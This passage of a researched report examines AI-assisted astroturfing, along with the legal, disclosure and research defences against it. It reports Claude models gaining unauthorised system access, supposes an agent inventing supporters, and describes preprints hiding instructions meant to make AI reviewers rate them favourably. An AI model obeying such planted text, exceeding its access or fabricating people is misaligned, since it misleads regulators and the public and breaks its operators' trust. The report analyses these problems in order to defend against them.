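where *n* is the number of insiders multiplied by the number of years. Three insiders have about an 89% chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, compared with 2% for a hundred. If the three only need to stay quiet for the two years it takes to defeat one rule, their chance is over 99%.

Firms that sell influence find it harder to stay small and avoid notice. Someone leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, and two groups of outside researchers reviewed them. Kunst and colleagues report that the files describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates material in bulk. Consultants also advertise to win new clients, which a company running agents in-house would not need to do. Matt Klink, for example, took credit for the emails against Southern California's gas-appliance rules.

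### Models that leave no outside record

If an influence campaign uses a commercial chatbot, the provider may notice and ban the account. Campaigns can avoid this by downloading open-weight models and running them on their own computers.

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether such models were good enough for political messaging. He used three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters and a smaller one built into Google's Chrome browser. Each played eight political characters, from far left to far right, in 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had won the poster over, for 11,520 replies in all.

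None of the models refused. Their median scores for keeping to the assigned style, tone and politics were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Arguing also made the models more extreme. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right characters' replies to the original post counted as extreme, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument.

Qwen3-30B, one of the four models, graded all the replies, including its own, which received the lowest average marks for staying in character. Olejnik set it up this way to show that one person could automate the quality control as well as the writing. As a result, no human judged the quality of the replies. The study also didn't measure whether they would persuade anyone.

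Olejnik thinks the characters' consistency could help investigators detect them, because they kept the same politics and manner across topics. Investigators could ask a suspicious account the same question in several ways, or check whether its answers match the life story it has given. But he did not compare the characters with real people, and committed activists can also be very repetitive. An operator could also tell the model to be less consistent.

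Even a good detector would flag mostly real people if AI accounts were rare enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform has a million accounts and AI runs 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 95% of the AI accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 950 AI accounts and 9,990 real people, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be AI.

Platforms hold better evidence, such as when accounts post and how they are connected. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for some of this non-public data through an EU portal. Kunst and colleagues note that the rules don't specify whether platforms must release such data, and that platforms have delayed or refused requests even for public data.

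Finding an AI-run account doesn't reveal who paid for it. Investigators would still need contracts, bank records or the operator's computer. If the operator runs the model locally, the AI provider has no copy of the work, but the operator may well keep one.

### Prompts as evidence

A tobacco executive could explain a plan over lunch and leave no record, but someone directing an AI agent might have to type an instruction to write 2,000 letters from worried parents, vary the wording and leave out the client's name. The agent's log would be better evidence than most of the tobacco memos because it would show the intention, the time and the resulting letters. A careful operator could make the instruction sound innocent, for example by asking for sample letters about heating costs. But agents need a lot of direction on long tasks, and it would be hard to disguise the purpose every time.

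Prosecutors have already used a court order to read a defendant's conversations with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to work on his defence. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Rakoff (2026) rejected Heppner's claim that the documents were confidential legal material. Claude was not a lawyer, Heppner's own lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic had warned users in its privacy policy that it might share their data with others, including regulators.

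Other courts have been more protective. A federal court in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself could keep her AI-assisted legal preparation private, because AI programs are "tools, not persons", according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) describes similar rulings by state courts in New York and Texas that June. The Texas judge still made the plaintiff disclose which case materials he had shared with ChatGPT.

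All of these people were preparing for a court case. Someone who asks a model for a thousand letters to an air-quality board isn't doing that, so these rulings offer them little protection. A company might get more protection by having its lawyers run the campaign, as the tobacco companies did with some of their research. Rakoff left this possibility open, saying that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it. But American courts don't protect communications with a lawyer that are used to further a fraud. In the Minnesota tobacco case, the judge used that exception to open about 39,000 documents.

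Experts who testify have less protection. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell, and a magistrate judge ordered the group to hand over the prompts its expert had used to select documents for her report. Spencer Fane reports that the order was on hold in July 2026 while the group challenged it. If the order stands, lawyers could use the same reasoning to demand prompts from an industry expert who had used AI to find faults in studies of a chemical.

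### Will the logs still exist?

Courts can make an AI company keep chats it would otherwise delete. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones. In June, Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order. He thought it fair to infer that some users would want to delete chats because those users were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the general duty to preserve new chats ended that September, though OpenAI must still keep much of what it had saved by then.

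Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant chats instead. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had properly weighed users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output and parts of a journal kept by the company's president, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

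These orders would be less useful against an influence campaign than their size suggests. The publishers wanted to know what ChatGPT had produced and didn't need to know who had asked for it. The 20 million chats also came only from personal accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). A public relations firm would probably use a business account or connect its own software to the model through an API. A plaintiff would do better to demand the logs from the firm itself, if it had kept them.

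Without a court order, the provider soon deletes many of its copies. The table's terms for personal accounts come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* The other terms come from OpenAI's *Your data*, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The companies can keep data longer when the law requires it.

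| How the campaign uses AI | What the provider normally keeps |
|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT account | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Logs for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | No prompts or answers, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Personal Claude account | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged for breaking the rules |
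| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days, longer if needed to enforce the rules |
| Claude's most capable models | At least 30 days, with exceptions for some businesses |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | Nothing |

Chat logs kept for 30 days could be deleted before a 60-day comment period closes. New York's attorney general reached the first settlements over the fake net-neutrality comments four years after the comments were filed. By then, even flagged chats would usually be gone. Investigators who suspect a campaign therefore need to request its logs within weeks. Companies that expect a lawsuit must keep relevant records, and judges can penalise them for deleting evidence, but companies running a campaign that nobody suspects have little reason to expect a lawsuit.

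Anthropic also plans to give businesses more control over their logs. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that will let customers store monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, starting in late 2026. Software will look for serious misuse and alert the customer, and no Anthropic employee will have to review the alert. OpenAI is testing a similar system in which its staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

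Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this. At a public relations firm, though, the person who receives the alert might be running the campaign. AI companies also have a harder time investigating influence operations when their employees can't read the chats. But litigants can seek logs in a company's own storage through discovery, just as they can seek its emails.

### Who would be liable?

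The client usually has the most money and the best protection from blame. A company is generally responsible for what it tells a contractor to do, but it can say that it asked for real supporters and got fake ones. Broadband for America's members were in roughly that position in 2021, when only the contractors paid penalties. Investigators can still use payments and contracts to trace a campaign to the client, whether a person or an AI wrote the letters.

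Consultants are easier to sue because they signed the contracts and ran the accounts. But AI lets a very small firm do work that once needed a large one, and a firm with three employees and rented software may have little money to pay damages.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields social media platforms from most liability for what their users post. The protection is less certain for a company whose own AI writes the campaign's letters, because the law doesn't cover material that a company helped to create. Courts haven't settled how that applies to text from a language model.

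The developer of a general-purpose model is further removed from the campaign. In 2023 the US Supreme Court decided in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the Islamic State the same services as everyone else. A court might well take a similar view of a developer whose chatbot drafts letters for anyone who asks. A developer that knew about a particular fraud and kept helping would be at greater legal risk. The developer of an open-weight model probably wouldn't know that a campaign was using it.

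AI agents can also do things nobody asked for. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. If the operator of an influence campaign asked an agent to find 5,000 supporters by Friday, the agent might invent them.

The operator could not simply blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

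Fraud is harder to prove because it usually requires intent. California's new law on public comments likewise bans only *knowing* use of AI to impersonate people. If the agent's log showed that it was inventing names, and the operator read this and let it continue, the operator would have a poor defence. An operator who never read the log might escape liability, which gives campaigners a reason not to read it.

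### Rights to speak and petition

Some hidden campaigns are legal in the United States even after their sponsors are exposed. In the 1950s, eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to turn the public and legislators against long-distance trucking. The firm presented much of its material as the views of independent groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. The court called the deception "reprehensible" but said it made no difference under that law, because the railroads were trying to influence legislation.

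The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after that case and a second one from 1965, protects people from antitrust claims for petitioning the government. Lower courts have extended it to many other civil claims. A company that used AI to help real supporters write to a regulator could probably rely on the doctrine, even if the company hid its own role.

The protection doesn't cover a "sham", such as a series of baseless filings meant only to burden a competitor. Courts also tolerate less deception in a formal hearing than in lobbying a legislature, and notice and comment doesn't fit neatly into either category. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to protect a steel-conduit maker that had helped pack a private standards meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit. When the tobacco companies appealed against Judge Kessler's racketeering judgment, the appeals court ruled in 2009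 that neither the doctrine nor the First Amendment protected deliberate fraud. Invented signers and fabricated data are therefore much easier to challenge in court than a thousand real people using the same AI tool.

The First Amendment also protects a good deal of anonymous speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court overturned an Ohio woman's fine for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. But in 1954 it had upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to disclose their spending. A rule that makes companies report what they pay for is therefore more likely to survive than one that restricts what their supporters post.

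### Disclosure rules in force

California's 2018 bot law bans using an undisclosed bot to deceive people online to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. It usually wouldn't cover a bot trying to sway an air-quality board. It also usually wouldn't cover a person who posts AI-written text, because it applies only to accounts that are almost entirely automated.

The EU's rules cover more. The transparency duties in Article 50 of its AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026 (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. AI companies must also mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Fines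 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

The labelling rule has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed, if someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Kunst and colleagues argue that a campaign could escape the rule by having people lightly check its posts, but that may not be enough, since somebody would still have to accept responsibility. The Act also exempts people using AI for personal purposes, which could cover volunteers who post a campaign's text on their own accounts. A private letter to an official may fall outside the rule too, because it isn't published. Rewording can remove the marks that identify text as AI-written, and operators of open-weight models can leave them out. Most importantly, readers can't learn from an AI label who paid for the text.

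Lobbying registers are meant to provide that information, but many omit grassroots campaigns. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists to report work aimed at officials, but not money spent persuading the public to contact those officials. In 2007 the Senate voted to remove a provision that would have covered firms paid to organise such campaigns. Washington state does require sponsors to report grassroots spending above a certain amount, and the EU's register also covers grassroots initiatives.

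For campaigns that lend AI-written text to real people, Kunst and colleagues propose making the companies that run the apps register like political action committees, the American groups that raise and spend money on elections. An app would have to register if it met three conditions:

- it writes or selects most of what its users post
- it coordinates the content and timing from the centre
- a political actor pays it to do so

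Users wouldn't have to register, which protects their right to speak. But the proposal suits election campaigns better than industry ones. A chemical company might not count as a political actor, and if it built its own app for employees and dealers, it wouldn't be paying anyone else to run it. Adding grassroots spending to lobbying registers would close more of the gap, because the company would have to report its costs whether a person, a template or a language model wrote the letters. A company could still hide the spending, but prosecutors would then only have to prove that it failed to report a payment, which is easier than proving fraud.

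## Would independent research, expert review and public warnings still work?

Lawsuits and lobbying registers deal with a campaign once somebody has noticed it. Other defences are meant to keep a campaign from working, by separating research from a sponsor's money, having experts weigh all the evidence together, or warning the public about misleading arguments. Most evidence on how well these defences work predates AI, which now makes some of them cheaper to run and others easier to get around.

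### Keeping a sponsor's money out

Several journals, including *PLOS Medicine* since 2010 and the *BMJ* since 2013, refuse research funded by tobacco companies. Universities have been more reluctant to refuse the money. They depend increasingly on corporate funding and, according to UCSF's description of its research on the subject, worry that banning one source could lead to restrictions on others. In 2007 the University of California's regents compromised: researchers could still apply for tobacco company grants, but only after a scientific review and with the chancellor's approval.

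A ban on industry funding depends on knowing where the money came from. In 2021 the *European Respiratory Journal*, which bars authors with tobacco ties, retracted a paper on COVID-19 after learning that two of the paper's authors had not disclosed such ties. By then Philip Morris International had promised about $80 million a year to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, so a researcher with a grant from the foundation could name a health foundation as the funder. There is little evidence on whether the bans changed what published research concludes. They may also matter less now, because if a company's employee can reanalyse a public dataset with an AI agent for a few dollars, the company doesn't need to fund a university to do it.

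Governments have also tried to keep the tobacco industry away from policy. Under Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, countries must protect their health policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons* quotes 2008 guidelines under which officials should deal with the industry only when "strictly necessary" to regulate it. The paper also points out that e-cigarettes gave tobacco companies a new reason to talk to policymakers.

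Compliance has been patchy. *European Union implementation of Article 5.3 of the Framework Convention* (Hawkins and Holden, 2018) reports that earlier analyses found it "piecemeal and insufficient" in many places, with governments often relying on general transparency rules. *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour* (Bialous, 2019) concludes that the treaty had not completely prevented interference. *Implementing the World Health Organization* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 of the 19 Indian states that had adopted such policies by 2023, and still describes implementation as "far from desired". The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

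Limiting contact between officials and industry may help where governments do it. Assunta and Dorotheo (2015), in *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, scored seven Southeast Asian countries and found that those with more unnecessary contact also had more industry influence on policy. But seven countries is a small sample, and both measures came from the same score sheet. Limits on meetings also do little to stop written messages, so an official who refuses to meet tobacco lobbyists may still read hundreds of AI-written letters that appear to come from shopkeepers.

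A third approach is to accept industry money but give industry no control over the research. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, founded in 1980, gets about half its core funding from EPA and half from vehicle makers. One committee chooses the studies, another reviews them, and the institute publishes the results whether or not they suit its sponsors. In the 1990s industry groups demanded the raw data, which researchers had promised to keep confidential, from two large studies linking soot to deaths. The institute picked an outside team to examine the data, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main findings. Critics kept attacking the studies, but they could no longer claim that the work hadn't been independently checked.

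### Who pays for research on AI?

AI companies fund much of the research on their own products. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They looked at professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. AI companies also control the most capable models, so outsiders often need their cooperation to study them.

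AI companies also lobby heavily. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 3,400 people lobbying the US government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. But AI companies don't all want the same thing, unlike the tobacco companies, which kept a common front for over forty years. Investors and OpenAI's president backed a political fund, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, that supports candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in 2026.

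Critics warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants from the people meant to restrain it. The argument for letting AI companies take part in regulation is that they know their systems best. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

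Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources cited in them. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This is evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with science, at least in this setting.

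But the figures may understate what industry supplies. Trade associations, which Tran and colleagues counted separately, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, so a company can leave the detailed argument to its association. The researchers also excluded reports attached to comments and couldn't tell what was on the websites that businesses cited most. A company might also submit its own test results without a citation. The researchers didn't measure whether the evidence influenced anyone.

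Commenters in every sector commonly cited their own work. Just 38 of them, including universities, civil society groups and companies, accounted for 55% of these citations. Preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, made up 64% of businesses' citations of their own research, compared with 39% for universities. Businesses cited their own research only 117 times, so the difference needs further study.

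Tran and colleagues suggest that the companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a way to delay regulation. Kehoe's promise to act on proof delayed regulation of leaded petrol. Asking for evidence about a new technology is still reasonable if people outside the companies can gather it. The Health Effects Institute seems a better model for this than Article 5.3, because regulators can't learn much about a private AI system without talking to its maker. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies put over $10 million into an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers. No government shared the cost, so the fund depends more on the companies' goodwill than the institute does.

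### Can expert reviews keep up?

In a systematic review, researchers search for every relevant study using a method set in advance, then weigh the studies together. This makes it harder for a company to mislead people by circulating only the studies that favor it. Hazard panels, such as those convened by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, use similar reviews to judge whether something causes cancer.

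Because reviewers have to consider every study, someone can skew a review by adding many studies. Suppose ten independent studies find that a chemical raises the risk of a disease by 20%, and its maker adds ten studies of the same size that find no increase. A simple average halves the apparent increase to 10%. If the reviewers instead group the studies by who paid for them, they see a 20% increase in one group and none in the other, and can investigate why. When papers are mass-produced, this grouping matters more and takes more work.

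Companies often know what a panel will examine, too. Advisers to the cancer agency made the sweetener aspartame a high priority for review in 2019, and a significant number of the aspartame papers with industry ties appeared afterward. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* that this may reflect commercial interest in the verdict. Independent scientists might also have taken up the subject because it had just become prominent.

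DeBono and colleagues tested a tool called InfluenceMapper on 2,046 studies that the agency had reviewed for benzene, cobalt and aspartame. Software first extracted the funding statements, acknowledgements and declarations of interest. A small OpenAI model, trained further on 7,861 labelled papers, then listed the organisations and classified their ties to the study or its authors. People decided which organisations counted as industry and checked every industry tie the tool identified.

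| Tie that the tool reported | Correct for benzene | Correct for cobalt | Correct for aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry funded the study | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| An author received an industry research grant | 83% | 59% | 54% |
| An author consulted for industry | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The tool is therefore reliable when it identifies a study as industry-funded, but a reviewer who trusted it on grants would wrongly accuse many scientists. DeBono and colleagues did not test how many ties the tool missed. Between 4% and 8% of the studies disclosed industry funding, but the share that received it is probably higher.

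Identifying the organisations was harder than the reading. The tool found roughly 3,250, and nearly half had an unclear connection to industry or could not be identified. It is hard to tell from a name like "Benzene Health Research Consortium" whether an organisation has ties to industry. DeBono and colleagues counted the Health Effects Institute as industry-funded and listed four of its benzene studies as potential conflicts of interest. That is correct by their definition, but it treats an institute designed to limit sponsors' control much like the American Petroleum Institute, which funded ten. Reviewers need to know both who a funder was and what it was allowed to do.

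Bero told the National Academies workshop that disclosure makes bias easier to study but doesn't remove it. She called for structural changes, such as publicly set research priorities and independent publishers. A sponsor can also disclose everything and still steer research by choosing which topics to fund. She noted that Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund studies of exercise than of sugar.

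Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. In 2025 the news organisation Nikkei found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions, some in white text, for AI systems to review the papers favourably. A company that knew how a regulator's software worked could try something similar, so reviewers should strip out hidden text and check samples by hand.

AI may be more useful in the archives. At one document a minute and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 217 years to read the 26 million in the UCSF library:

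26,000,000 ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 217

Reading the whole library with a model priced at $2 per million tokens would cost about $104,000 if the average document were 2,000 tokens long. In 2025 researchers released OIDA-QA, a set of questions and answers for testing models on the library's opioid files. A model can only search files that are already public, and historians would still have to confirm what it found, because old scans are hard to read and a memo can mean something different once you know who received it.

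### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people about a misleading technique before they meet it, so that it persuades them less. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested it on "false balance", news coverage that gives mainstream scientists and contrarians equal weight. The warning explained how tobacco companies had staged a scientific debate. Participants then estimated the share of climate scientists who agree that people are warming the planet. The actual share is about 97%.

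| What participants read | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| False-balance article only | 63.5% |
| Warning, then the article | 70.0% |
| The 97% figure, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both, then the article | 83.9% |

The warning cancelled the article's effect, but the 97% figure had a much larger effect than the warning. The article had no statistically significant effect on whether people accepted that humans were causing warming or supported climate policy, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would protect those views.

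In a second experiment, the misleading text described a petition in which 31,000 people with science degrees rejected human-caused warming. Over 99% of them had no expertise in climate science. The warning used an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians called Lucky Strike cigarettes "less irritating". Estimates averaged 54.5% among people who read neither text, 44.5% among those who read only about the petition, and 51.6% among those who read the warning first. These differences could be due to chance, but among strong supporters of free markets the petition had a clearer effect and the warning prevented it. People who read only the warning averaged 50.4%, slightly less than those who read neither text. That could also be chance, though warnings about fake experts might make people suspicious of real ones.

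Later researchers made the warnings shorter and more general. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made 90-second videos about techniques such as emotional language and false choices. About 967,000 YouTube users watched one as an advertisement. Within a day, some of them answered a question about which technique a headline used, as did a comparison group who hadn't seen the video. The researchers got 22,632 answers and found an effect of *h* = 0.09, just below the 0.10 they had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. That means at most about 4.5 percentage points more correct answers. One of the five researchers worked for Jigsaw, part of Google, which owns YouTube.

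Recognising a technique in a quiz is easier than noticing it unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed one of the same videos to people scrolling through a simulated feed (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*). The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of test posts about emotional language. The effect disappeared when the researchers added other manipulative techniques or used real tweets. Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, also studies a competing remedy, conversations with AI.

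Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) also ran a test on Twitter, where they could see what people posted. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, they found no improvement, but only about 7.5% of the people they targeted had seen the video. About 0.47% of the links people posted went to unreliable sites. Even if the video had cut this rate by a tenth among its viewers, the rate for the whole group would have fallen only to about 0.466%. The study therefore can't show that inoculation fails, and the researchers warn that choosing different time windows produced contradictory "significant" results.

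Estimates of how long the protection lasts also vary. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports effects lasting at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders. But Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research in which the effect of the emotional-language video wore off within 48 hours. A campaign against a rule can go on for years, so the public would need repeated warnings.

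Inoculation can also target exaggeration by people who want more regulation. *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) reports an experiment with 521 people in which inoculation made participants better at recognising manipulative posts about inevitable climate catastrophe.

### Correcting people afterwards

AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they believed and then had an AI model challenge it. On a scale of 0 to 100, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first study. In the second, which used the newer GPT-5.2, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject. About 23% of those who had leaned towards believing the theory afterwards leaned against it.

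The researchers removed possible causes one at a time. Telling people that the AI was trying to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did halving the length of its replies. Forbidding it to use evidence cut the effect to 3.8 points. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a conversation, which suggests that a health agency could correct people by letter or email.

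Whether people think they are talking to an AI seems to matter less than the evidence it gives them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when people thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed even though people know they are talking to a chatbot.

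*Just the Facts* measured belief immediately afterwards, but the effect in the same researchers' original 2024 experiments showed no sign of fading after two months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's influence on political attitudes had mostly faded after five to ten months, by which time they could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. The effect of learning that a specific claim is false may last longer than the effect of hearing a good case for a policy, though the experiments differed in other ways. Corrections also don't seem to teach people to judge new claims, a skill in which *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found no lasting improvement.

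### Does defence scale as cheaply as attack?

Anyone who can use AI to correct a false belief can also use it to spread one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told AI models to argue for or against it.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
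|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told it to argue in favour. AI companies can therefore build models that resist this use, but a campaign can choose another model or run an open one. Requiring accurate claims doesn't fully solve the problem either. The most accurate conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it, because the model selected true facts that seemed to support a false conclusion.

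The defenders did have some advantages. People were much more willing to share posts against a conspiracy theory after hearing the case against it, while hearing the case in favour had little effect on sharing. A correction delivered straight after the first study's misleading conversations lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it below where it had started. But the researchers could correct everyone they had misled. In public, if a correction reaches a share *c* of those people and works equally well, the average change in belief is

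13.6 − 19.2*c*

This reaches zero when *c* is about 0.71, so defenders would have to reach about seven in ten of the people the campaign had persuaded, possibly without knowing who they are.

Both sides have to pay for attention. The Twitter inoculation campaigns cost $15,563 for about 141,000 video views, or 11 cents a view. If each view had the largest effect found on YouTube, it would cost about $2.45 to get one more person to recognise the technique a day later. A company advertising to the public faces similar prices. But a company that only wants to give an agency more objections to answer can send them for almost nothing, while the agency still needs a person who knows the subject for each reply.

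The conspiracy experiments also gave defenders an advantage they may not have in industry disputes. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories as false, and there is plenty of evidence against the famous ones. When a chemical is new and its maker has done most of the testing, an AI arguing for caution has little evidence to cite.

### When official science is weak or distrusted

Reviews and corrections need reliable evidence, much of which comes from governments. In 2025 President Trump withdrew a 2021 memorandum on scientific integrity and ordered agencies to rely on "gold standard" science that is transparent and reproducible. Few people would object to those aims, but applying them strictly could lead an agency to set aside studies that use confidential medical records, which nobody can publish in full. The EPA announced in July 2025 that it was closing its research office, and the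 United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

Even good evidence may persuade only one side. Tran and colleagues cite research finding that only 5% of the scientific papers used by congressional committees and partisan think tanks were cited by both political sides. In Cook and colleagues' first experiment, telling people about the 97% agreement reduced trust in climate scientists among the strongest supporters of free markets, even though it raised their estimates of agreement. AI doesn't avoid this problem. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when it seems biased, even when it argues for the consensus among academic economists.

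Universities, foreign agencies and jointly funded institutes can fill some of the gap, as Patterson did when he measured lead outside the industry's laboratory. But they need money, and the Health Effects Institute gets half of its funding from EPA. AI can make their analysis cheaper, but it can't replace the measurements. In April 2025 the US government laid off its specialists in childhood lead poisoning while Milwaukee was dealing with lead paint in its schools. When the city asked for federal help, nobody was available. The government reversed those layoffs in June.
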